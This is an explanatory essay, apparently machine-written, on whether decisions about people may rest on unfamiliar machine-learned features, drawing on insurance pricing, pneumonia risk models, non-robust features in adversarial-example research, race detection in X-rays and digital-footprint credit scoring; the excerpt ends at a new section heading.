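# May legal and moral decisions rest on machine-learned features that humans would not use?

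## What does it mean for a model to use a feature that people would not?

Insurers, lenders, employers and courts make many decisions about people with the help of machine-learned models, programs that derive their own rules from records of past cases. Some of those rules depend on things that no underwriter, bank manager or judge would have thought to ask about, and a few depend on patterns that people have no word for. Whether a decision about a person may rest on such features is unsettled in both law and ethics.

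The British newspaper The Sun asked comparison sites for car insurance quotes that differed only in the customer's email address. On one site, the insurer Admiral quoted £467.04 for a driver with a Hotmail address and £435.68 for the same driver with a Gmail address, according to Insurance Times' *Investigation by The Sun finds Hotmail users pay higher premiums*. Admiral did not deny it and told the newspaper that "certain domain names are associated with more accidents than others." The consumer website MoneySavingExpert (2018) then tried three addresses on three comparison sites and found that some insurers' quotes did seem to change with the address, though in no set pattern.

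Admiral reported an association between Hotmail addresses and crashes but did not explain it. Hotmail users may differ from Gmail users in age or habits, and presumably nobody at Admiral believes that using Hotmail causes crashes. An actuary could have found this association by hand, but machine learning finds many more like it because of how developers train models.

### How a model comes to rely on a feature

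A feature is any property of a case that a model uses to reach its output, whether somebody supplied it as an input or the model formed it during training. The target is the outcome that developers train the model to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each record held 46 features, from age and heart rate to chest X-ray findings, and the target was whether the patient died. Of these patients, 1,542 died. The training program adjusted the model to fit the outcomes in 9,847 of the records. The researchers used the other 4,352 to test how well the model predicted deaths among patients whose records were not used in training.

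One of their models has a form simple enough to write out:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The x's are the patient's features, β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is a curve that shows how much a feature raises or lowers the risk. Training determines the shape of every curve. The program optimises only fit, so it will draw a curve that slopes the "wrong" way if that curve fits the deaths better.

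Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, contrast this with an admissions committee, which argues about which criteria matter and how much. Developers of a model argue mostly about the target, and perhaps about which inputs to offer, and training then sets the weights solely to maximise accuracy. Developers can also penalise complexity, which gives shorter rules, but a short rule, such as the Hotmail surcharge, may be as baffling as a long one.

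A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who died) above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put a typical deployed model between 0.7 and 0.8, so it misranks 20 to 30 percent of such pairs. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it can't be used to tell whether a model relies on sensible or absurd features.

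Some features are proxies, which predict because they stand in for another characteristic, possibly one that the law protects. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses a hypothetical case from James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, in which an employer's model sorts applicants by musical taste, and taste correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. The model may be detecting the group indirectly, or it may be detecting an unobserved trait that shapes both taste and performance. In a cruder example, the Sun's investigation also found higher quotes for drivers named Mohammad. Most people can guess what a first name might stand in for, but they can only speculate about an email domain.

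### Unfamiliar features

The email domain is a nonintuitive feature because nobody can explain its link to the outcome, even though everyone knows what an email domain is. A better-known example comes from hiring. *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (Government Executive, 2015) reported a finding by researchers at Cornerstone, a company that analysed job-test data. People who took the test in a browser they had to choose for themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, performed better and stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than users of Safari or Internet Explorer. Cornerstone's chief analytics officer, Michael Housman, said the research had found nothing to suggest causality. After the correlation was found, he offered the reasonable theory that people who install a browser tend to make active choices.

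A model can also combine familiar features in ways that nobody would have. Caruana and colleagues allowed their pneumonia model to use pairs of its 46 features, and the fitting procedure kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair was age and cancer. Among patients without cancer, the risk of death rose with age, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, which the researchers attributed to the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Another pair was the levels of urea nitrogen and sodium in the blood, a combination few laypeople would have picked. A person can inspect a pair's effect on a coloured chart, but neural networks also combine three or more features, and the same 46 features form 15,180 triples.

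The most extreme case is the unnamed feature, a pattern that a model has learned and that people have no word or concept for. The standard example is predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). A neural network that Poplin and colleagues trained on nearly 1.8 million such photographs achieved an AUC of 0.97. The features responsible "remain elusive", according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have tried heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, but Delavari and colleagues point out that these show which region mattered,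 not what in that region mattered.

Yamashita's group measured 42 named features, among them the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it, and fed them to an ordinary regression, which scored about 0.80. Some of the gap between that and the large network's 0.97 is surely due to data, so the whole gap can't be credited to unnamed features. The network had about a thousand times as many photographs to learn from, and in a comparison by Delavari and colleagues, networks trained on only two or three thousand scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Still, no list of named measurements has yet accounted for what the large network does.

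Unfamiliar features are those that are nonintuitive or unnamed. The distinction between the two is not sharp, and combinations of named features can fall on either side. "Young and has cancer" is a description, but a weighted combination of thirty blood values is hardly one, even though each value has a name. Image classifiers' non-robust features, which predict well but which tiny changes to the pixels can reverse, count as unnamed.

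### Four complaints about models

People who object to algorithms often call them "black boxes". Selbst and Barocas think the phrase conflates several complaints, and they distinguish four, building on a scheme by Jenna Burrell.

A model may be secret, in that people do not know it exists or how it works. Or it may be public but understandable only to experts, as published source code is. Both complaints can also apply without machine learning, since a bank can keep a paper rulebook secret or write it in jargon.

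A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone, even an expert, to follow. Selbst and Barocas link this to the model's mathematical properties. A model is easier to follow if it has few inputs, if its output makes no sudden jumps, and if each input changes the output at a constant rate, or at least always in the same direction. They adopt the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test of whether a person could run the model in their head. They admit that this is a thin notion of understanding, because someone could work out what the model will do without knowing why it does it.

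A model is nonintuitive when people can see which relationship it relies on but cannot tell a sensible story about why the relationship holds. Selbst and Barocas reserve "unintuitive" for a result that one would not have expected but grasps at once when someone explains it, and "counterintuitive" for a result opposite to what one expected. Both terms presuppose that people have relevant intuitions, while "nonintuitive" is for cases in which people have no intuition either way.

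A model can have one of these properties without the other. A car insurance tariff that adds £30 for a Hotmail address is nonintuitive but easy to apply. A credit model with four hundred inputs, each a plain fact about a borrower's debts and payments, may be inscrutable even though no single input would surprise anyone. The two problems also need different remedies. A clear description of the rules fixes inscrutability, but it doesn't help the driver with the Hotmail address, who already knows the rule and wants to know the reason for it.

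Selbst and Barocas mention unnamed features only in a footnote, where they treat them as a kind of inscrutability. They set these features aside because, they argue, models for credit and similar decisions mostly use inputs that experts have designed, such as length of employment. That was a fair reason for credit scoring in 2018, but it does not cover decisions that start from a photograph, a voice recording or a page of text, where a network forms its own features.

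### Wrong features and strange ones

Intuition does catch some bad features. In one standard example, a research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Caruana and colleagues explain that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was so good that fewer of them died. Sending them home as "low risk" would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

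The project decided against the neural networks. Its members knew several ways to remove the asthma rule, but they worried that the networks had probably learned similar rules, perhaps about pregnant women, that nobody would be able to find. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their readable model to data from that project. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two suspicious ones that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk.

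Selbst and Barocas consider the asthma rule obviously wrong, but *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the unrepaired model is correct for actuarial use. A health insurer wants to know who will die given the care that patients usually get, and asthmatics do die less often under that care. The doctors wanted to know who would be in danger without it. The model predicted death in both cases, which matched only the insurer's goal. So a feature can be sound for one decision and dangerous for another, and we can't tell which by inspecting the model alone.

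The other illustration is a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built in this flaw deliberately for *Why Should I Trust You?*, although Selbst and Barocas write that the program's makers discovered it. They trained a classifier on twenty photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, to see whether people would notice. Their subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

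Snow is easy to recognize as a mistake because it has a name, it is plainly no part of being a wolf, and we can easily think of a story about how the mistake arose. But Selbst and Barocas describe an experience that weakens the case for such stories. Before they checked the source, they disagreed about which of the two animals had been in the snow, and they suspect that they would have found the opposite story equally convincing.

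They then change the pneumonia example and suppose that the model had tied the risk to skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor could not quickly dismiss the link as an error or readily explain why it should hold. It would be "simply perceived as strange", and engineers and lawyers tend to start from opposite presumptions about what to do with it. Whether a link seems strange also depends on what people know. Caruana and colleagues' model did find that cancer in general raises the risk, and they could offer explanations, such as drugs that suppress the immune system. A determined oncologist might stretch one of those explanations to cover skin cancer. Without further data, it is hard to say whether that would be an insight or a rationalisation, and the same is true of Housman's theory about browsers.

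### Legitimacy

Even if a feature that people would not use predicts well, people may still ask whether anyone should base decisions on it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a question of legitimacy, meaning whether it is morally justifiable to use machine learning, or any automation, for a given kind of decision at all. They separate this from the question of how different groups fare and put it first, because there is little point in distributing an unjust institution's decisions more evenly.

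Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. If colour has nothing to do with speed, the choice is arbitrary, even if the coach applies the rule consistently. But if the only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster, then colour predicts speed until the supplier changes its stock. They think people might still find the method foolish or even objectionable, partly because a real coach may have no way of knowing whether these conditions hold.

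Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, would say that all of this concerns how well the coach chooses, whereas legitimacy concerns who is entitled to choose. Being a far better investor than your friend doesn't give you the right to run your friend's finances. They therefore distinguish legitimacy from accuracy, fairness, expertise and efficiency, and criticise Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan for mixing them. They also distinguish it from public acceptance, since people thought Enron was an upstanding company until its misconduct came out.

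The criticism is right that accuracy alone cannot entitle anyone to decide. But the coach example still holds, because someone with every right to pick the team may have no right to pick it on a whim. Legitimacy can therefore be defined as whether a decision-maker is entitled to decide in this way at all, regardless of what the public believes or how equally groups fare.

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that firms that price insurance, set loan terms or screen job applicants may already hold that power legitimately, under laws made by a legitimate government. They ask for a new justification when automation gives power to a new party, such as the company that designs the model, or substantially changes how decisions are made. Admiral has long had the right to price its policies. Stone and Mittelstadt's account does not settle whether pricing by email domain is the same right, exercised on odd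 evidence, or a new power that Admiral would have to justify.

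## Are such features real patterns or accidents of the data?

If the link between Hotmail addresses and car accidents were a fluke in one year's claims, nobody could defend Admiral's surcharge on Hotmail users, even if the company has the right to set its own prices. But a feature may also predict an outcome in an insurer's or a hospital's records for reasons other than chance.

A chance correlation holds in one set of records and disappears in others. In confounding, a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome. Age, for example, may affect both which email provider people choose and how often they crash, in which case the provider predicts accidents only because it tracks age. An artefact is a systematic pattern that arises when a method of measuring or processing interacts with the world, such as a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image. A real pattern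 belongs to the people or things themselves and would show up however anyone measured them.

These categories describe where a pattern comes from, which doesn't settle whether anyone can use it. A chance correlation is useless, but a confounded one may serve an insurer well as long as the third factor doesn't change.

### Testing a thousand features

Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 candidate features, of which 20 truly predict accidents. The test has 80 percent power, so it passes 80 percent of those 20. Its false-positive rate is 5 percent, so it also passes 5 percent of the other 980.

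- True features that pass: 20 × 0.80 = 16
- Useless features that pass: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- Share of passing features that are real: 16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%

About three in four of the insurer's discoveries are flukes because it tested so many unpromising candidates. The test itself is sound. If an actuary had proposed a single feature with an even chance of being real, passing the test would have made it 94 percent likely to be real. Human intuition would have ruled out most of the unpromising candidates beforehand, but perhaps also some of the 20 real ones.

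The insurer can now test the 65 survivors on a second, independent sample of drivers.

- True features that pass again: 16 × 0.80 = 12.8
- Useless features that pass again: 49 × 0.05 = 2.45
- Share of passing features that are real: 12.8 / 15.25 ≈ 84%

A third sample would raise the share to about 99 percent, but by then the insurer would have lost about half of the 20 true features, since each round misses a fifth of those that remain.

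Developers of machine-learned models do something similar when they hold back records for testing, as Caruana and colleagues did with their pneumonia patients. This works only if the held-back records haven't already been used to choose a model. A team that tries hundreds of models on the same records and keeps the best one has the same problem as someone who tests a thousand features on one sample.

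### What a second sample cannot remove

Replication removes flukes because a useless feature is unlikely to predict the outcome by chance in two separate samples. It doesn't remove confounding, which isn't due to chance. If age explains the Hotmail effect in one sample of drivers, it will explain the effect in the next, and the link between asthma and surviving pneumonia would recur in any hospital that sends asthmatics straight to intensive care.

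Artefacts also recur if the second sample is collected with the same equipment. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical imaging, describes models meant to detect Covid-19 or pneumonia that had learned to recognise which institution an image came from. These models would have stayed accurate on new images from the same hospitals, because the hospitals with more sick patients would still have had more of them. Images from elsewhere could have exposed the problem, so a replication under different conditions is a better test than a larger one under the same conditions.

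Replication also can't protect against later changes in the population. A pattern that holds in a second sample of this year's drivers may not hold for next year's. People may change their behaviour because of the model. Once drivers learn that a Gmail address saves them £30, some will open a Gmail account without becoming better drivers.

### Patterns that people cannot see

An analyst can look for the third factor when the feature is an email domain, because everybody knows what that is, but not when the feature has no name. For years, many researchers suspected that the oddest unnamed features were noise. *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google altered a picture of a yellow school bus in 2013 so slightly that people could not see the change, yet a neural network classified the result as an ostrich. Researchers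 call such inputs adversarial examples and mostly treated them as bugs in the networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks were picking up something predictive in ordinary pictures, which the tiny alterations then reversed. They defined their terms for a problem with two classes, say dogs (y = +1) and cats (y = −1). A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that it averages zero over all images and has a variance of one. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

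E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over all images. In words, f tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where δ is a change to the image and "inf" picks the worst change from a permitted set, usually one of changes too small to notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

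Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 for some feature, and the worst permitted change lowers it by 0.5. The average under attack is then −0.2, so the feature on average indicates the wrong animal. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, but a very faint pattern that indicates the class is easy to hide or replace with another class's pattern.

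Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not inherently favor the ear. To find out whether such faint patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues tried to separate them from the robust features. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

The first experiment required a network that made little use of non-robust features. The researchers produced one by adversarial training, which alters each training image in whichever permitted way most misleads the network, so that features that small changes can reverse no longer help. They then built a new training image for every old one. They started from an unrelated picture, adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to the old image, and gave it the old image's label. The new images should therefore have contained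 the features that the robust network used and few other predictive features. As a control, they built a second set in the same way using a standard network. They trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on ordinary photographs, with and without attacks.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
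| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images built from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when the training images were derived from a robust one. At least some of the weakness therefore had to come from the data rather than the training method.

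In the second, more surprising experiment, the researchers altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting photographs would look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them correctly classified 63.3 percent of unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs, where guessing would score 10 percent. On nine classes selected from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, the figure was 87.9 percent.

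In that version the wrong labels were random. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the label of the next class, so a network that learned the visible shapes would mislabel every test image. The new networks still labeled 43.7 percent of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the ImageNet selection. They could only have done this by using the imperceptible alterations, which must have contained information about what new photographs show. This is strong evidence that the features were not flukes of the training images.

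### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill published several comments on this work and a reply. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version a little of the visible, robust information can leak into the alterations. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed and said this was one reason they had built the stricter version, where visible features point to the wrong label. Eric Wallace argued that the second network was merely copying what the first had learned from correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that copying could help on new photographs only if the copied features were predictive.

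In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples designed to fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, whereas the standard method fooled a new network 52.1 percent of the time. When he repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with his examples, the new network scored 2.5 percent on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7 percent for standard adversarial examples. So some adversarial examples contain nothing worth learning.

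Engstrom and colleagues replied that their claim was that useful non-robust features exist and that fixing bugs will not remove those features. They had not meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, or to claim that the data alone produce them. Nakkiran's result fits their claim. If networks learn nothing from alterations that fool only one network, then alterations that fool many networks plausibly do so by changing something that all those networks have learned from the data.

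Two of Nakkiran's objections are more serious. He considers the formal definition empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real images. Engstrom and colleagues, answering a related point from Goh, conceded that their definitions were looser than their experimental findings. They also maintained that networks trained on the stricter set learn the non-robust association better than the visible one. Nakkiran's replication found the same for one way of limiting the alterations (33.2 percent against 27.3) but the opposite for another (23.7 against 40.4). Networks can learn from invisible features, but whether they learn them better than visible ones seems to depend on the experimental set-up.

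### Later tests

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated both versions of the main experiment on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 percent. When they used alterations of Nakkiran's kind, the accuracies were 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about what guessing gives.

To estimate how common each kind is, they also trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, and counted an alteration as a bug if it barely changed the copies' outputs. About 40 percent of successful attacks were bugs when the attacker could shift each pixel by at most 3 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but only 0.2 percent were when the limit was 8 steps. Stronger attacks thus work almost entirely through features that separately trained networks share.

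The first experiment has held up less well. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on the supposedly robust images kept only 2.0 percent accuracy under an 8-step attack, compared with 61.6 percent for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on the first network used non-robust features, so the images still contained them. Robust features may be partly made up of non-robust ones. If so, nobody can remove all the non-robust features from a dataset and then rely on ordinary training to produce a robust network.

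Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether features extracted from networks trained with labels also help networks that learn without them, for example by filling in hidden patches of a picture or restoring a picture from noise. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79 percent of the accuracy achieved with the original images under all four training methods, while non-robust features kept only 31 percent under one of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, another photograph collection, non-robust features kept 65 percent under training with labels and 14 percent under training to restore noisy pictures. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Training with labels cannot by itself explain why only the non-robust features transferred poorly to other methods, because both kinds came from networks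 trained that way.

Theorists have tried to explain why networks learn such features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved for a simple two-layer network and artificial data that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature, and that adversarial training suppresses it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attributed networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has dimensions to keep them separate. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. In small models, adversarial training reduced the number of features to be packed, and the features lost were those that Ilyas and colleagues would class as non-robust.

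The claim that people cannot see any non-robust features is also less certain than it was in 2019. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that images that fool leading networks often fool people too, and *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found recognisable features in the changes made to images to fool networks. Some non-robust features may be faint versions of things that people do see.

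The follow-up most relevant to decisions about people uses medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random relabelling experiment on five sets of images, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks that could learn only from non-robust features scored 59 percent on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 percent, and 82 percent on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50 percent.

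Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On clean tissue slides, the ordinary network was 88.6 percent accurate and the adversarially trained one 76.1 percent. When the researchers blurred the slides, added noise or changed the contrast, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 24.9 percent and the other's to 45.8 percent. On retinal scans, the ordinary network was again more accurate on clean images (82.9 percent against 72.6) and less accurate on degraded ones (27.7 percent against 60.9). The degradation was artificial, and the researchers did not train the networks to cope with it. Such training might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a hospital that tested an ordinary network only on its own clean images would see the gain of at least ten points but not the loss of accuracy on degraded images.

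### Artefacts

Researchers debated in Distill whether adversarial examples exploit real patterns or flaws in the networks. The philosopher Buckner (2020) argued in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that researchers also had to consider artefacts, which are neither random noise nor part of the thing observed.

One of Buckner's examples is the Doppler effect. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it moves away, because the source is moving relative to the listener. The effect is perfectly regular, so a naive listener might conclude that the horn changes its note, and could seem to confirm this with any number of trains. Once physicists understood the cause, they could use the shift as evidence, and forecasters now use it to estimate how fast weather is approaching.

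Neural networks also produce artefacts. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced the patterns to a setting that controlled how the networks enlarged images, and found ways to reduce them. Nobody has a comparable theory of non-robust features, and until someone does, Buckner advises neither discarding these features nor using them naively.

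Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on how it is used. If an engineer approximates a signal with a sudden jump by adding smooth waves together, the sum overshoots at the jump, however many waves the engineer adds. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but distorts the signal's height. Buckner points out that it could help someone measure the rhythm of a heartbeat, but could lead to serious mistakes for someone measuring its voltage to set a pacemaker.

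### Green and grue

Buckner sees an older puzzle, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", behind the question of artefacts. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some time t or blue after it. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. These emeralds therefore seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colours after t. Examining more emeralds today would not help to choose between them.

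Goodman argued that whether grue seems contrived depends on which terms one starts with. We have to mention a time to define grue, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define green as grue before t and bleen afterwards, and would find green contrived. He concluded that we prefer green only because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying and justifying, which might be an accident of history.

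W. V. Quine thought that green things look alike to us because evolution shaped our perception, and ancestors who tracked such similarities tended to survive. That gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust the features we naturally perceive. A non-robust feature lacks this support because people do not perceive it and their ancestors never tested it.

But Quine expected mature sciences to gradually "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity" and keep whatever features made for the most successful theories, even if those features were not natural ones. Buckner argues that a follower of Quine should probably welcome unnamed features if they allowed better prediction and control. Quine's argument also seems to give us less reason to trust intuition about insurance or X-rays than about emeralds, because evolution had a long time to tune human colour vision but no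 time to tune anyone's sense of what goes with a car accident. An underwriter's hunches come from experience and culture, so we need some other reason to trust them.

### Sorting the features

Buckner proposes that researchers build a taxonomy of features. They would first separate features that predict reliably from those that do not, which ordinary testing already does. They would then separate the predictive features that people can understand from those they cannot, and divide the inscrutable ones into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only a non-human process can detect. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in each other's plumage that most people cannot, so a feature that people fail to recognise is not necessarily an artefact.

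Goh suggested that some non-robust features might be "ensembles", many weak signals that combine into one reliable feature, which science might want to keep. Others might be "containments", which mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Buckner compares containments to grue and would discard them, since a more reliable feature can always take their place. Engstrom and colleagues note that containments cannot explain the relabelling result, because the alterations would have reversed only the useless part, and the new networks would have learned to attach the useful part to the wrong label.

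Buckner recommends triangulation, a method from sociology, for telling artefacts from real patterns. Sociologists often lack a fully trustworthy instrument, so they study the same question with several methods and trust an answer that each method produces independently. In machine learning, this would mean training networks of different designs on the same data and checking whether the same feature appears in each. The tests by Li and colleagues amount to such a triangulation, and they suggest that the non-robust features of photographs are more like artefacts than Ilyas and colleagues had supposed.

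Triangulation can make an artefact look like a real feature, or a real feature look like an artefact. Methods that share a flaw will detect the same artefact. If every image comes from one scanner, for example, comparing different networks won't reveal which features the scanner introduced. A method may also miss a real feature that it is poorly suited to detect, just as human observers would miss birds' ultraviolet colours. Buckner admits that until researchers know which design choices produce which features, they can't be sure what to vary.

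### Race in X-rays

The best-studied unnamed feature in data about people shows how hard it can be to tell real patterns from accidents. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race. Their three sets of chest X-rays covered about 209,000 patients. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same set, and 0.96 to 0.98 on a set from another institution. Scores were lower for chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). Chance cannot explain such consistent results across so many patients.

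Gichoya and colleagues then looked for confounders. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Radiologists know of no sign of skin color on an X-ray, but Black patients have denser bones on average. To test whether bone density explained the result, the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images, which hardly changed the model's AUC.

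The researchers also could not find the signal in any one part of the image. The networks could usually predict race from just a ninth of it. They still predicted race after the researchers filtered out the coarse structure, which left pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays.

Their summary goes further than the evidence when it states that proxies do not explain the result. A test can exclude only measured confounders, and they acknowledge in their discussion that a combination of these and other features might be partly responsible. One control made a large difference. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was 0.75. They also mention an earlier study of 1,296 X-rays by other researchers that reached only 0.66, and suggest that its training method may be the reason.

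Later studies have found more ordinary explanations for part of the effect, at least in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly, and seemed to depend on known confounders. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks predicted race very accurately from magnetic resonance images of the heart, but responded most to regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images.

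*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traced some of the signal to how the images were taken. That part is an artefact in Buckner's sense, and it could easily persist across hospitals with similar equipment and habits. So the networks may be combining differences in bodies, health and imaging practice, and no study has yet shown how much each contributes.

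The signal could still do harm, because a hospital that never records race could deploy a diagnostic network that has access to it. Gichoya and colleagues write that such networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments do not establish that, because they deliberately trained the networks to predict race and found no new disparities in diagnosis. To learn whether a network trained to find disease also relies on race, someone has to test that network.

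## How much do such features improve decisions about people?

The case for permitting unfamiliar features rests mainly on accuracy, so its strength depends on how much they add to what decision-makers already know and whether the extra accuracy leads to better decisions. A real pattern can be of little use to a lender or a court that already has good information.

### Digital traces and unpaid bills

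The clearest evidence of a gain comes from a German online furniture shop that ships goods first and asks for payment within 14 days. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 of its orders from October 2015 to December 2016. The shop had a credit-bureau score, which drew on loans, credit cards and past payments, for 254,808 of these orders. It also recorded ten traces that customers leave by visiting the site and registering, such as their device, email provider and the time of day. Customers who ignored three reminders counted as defaulting.

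Berg and colleagues found large differences in default rates among customers with a bureau score:

| Customers | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Email from T-Online, a paid German service | 0.51% |
| Email from Hotmail | 1.45% |
| Email from Yahoo | 1.96% |
| Ordered at night | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their own email address | 5.09% |

The bureau score alone predicted default with an AUC of 0.683, and the ten traces alone reached 0.696. Berg and colleagues wrote in drafts of the study that the traces equalled or exceeded the bureau score, but softened this to "match" in the version published in 2020. The traces and the score together reached 0.736, which is the more important figure. Given pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the bureau score misranked about 32 in 100, and the combined model about 26. Combining the two helped because they were almost uncorrelated.

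These patterns are unlikely to be flukes. When the researchers fitted the model to half the orders and tested it on the other half, the AUC fell by less than 0.01. A model fitted to the first five months was about as accurate on the last five.

The study also compares orders before and after 19 October 2015, when the shop began using the traces. For one group of orders, mostly above €1,100, the shop had already been using the bureau score, so only the traces were new. In that group the default rate fell from 3.62 to 2.33 percent, while the share of customers allowed to pay later rose slightly, from 39.0 to 40.1 percent. This was not a randomised trial, but the drop was still about 35 percent after Berg and colleagues controlled for time trends and the type of purchase. They estimated that the shop saved about €35,000 a month on sales of €5.76 million. If its operating margin was 5 percent,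 that would raise its operating profit by more than a tenth.

The traces predicted default about as well among customers with no credit history as among the others. The shop accepted about 10 percent of these customers both before and after the change, although supporters of such scoring often hope that it will bring credit to such people. Their default rate fell from 11.65 to 6.44 percent, so the shop chose better among them. The shop said, however, that it could not have kept lending to them at the old default rate.

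It is harder to say how much of the gain came from nonintuitive features. People who buy iPhones tend to be richer than people who buy Android phones, so the device is an intuitive feature to use. Berg and colleagues separated the traces that cost money to change, such as the device, from those that don't, such as the hour of the order. The first group alone had an AUC of 0.61 and the second 0.67, so income is probably not the main explanation. Customers who order at night may be impulsive, but the researchers had no data on customers' finances or character to test this.

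### What photographs predict

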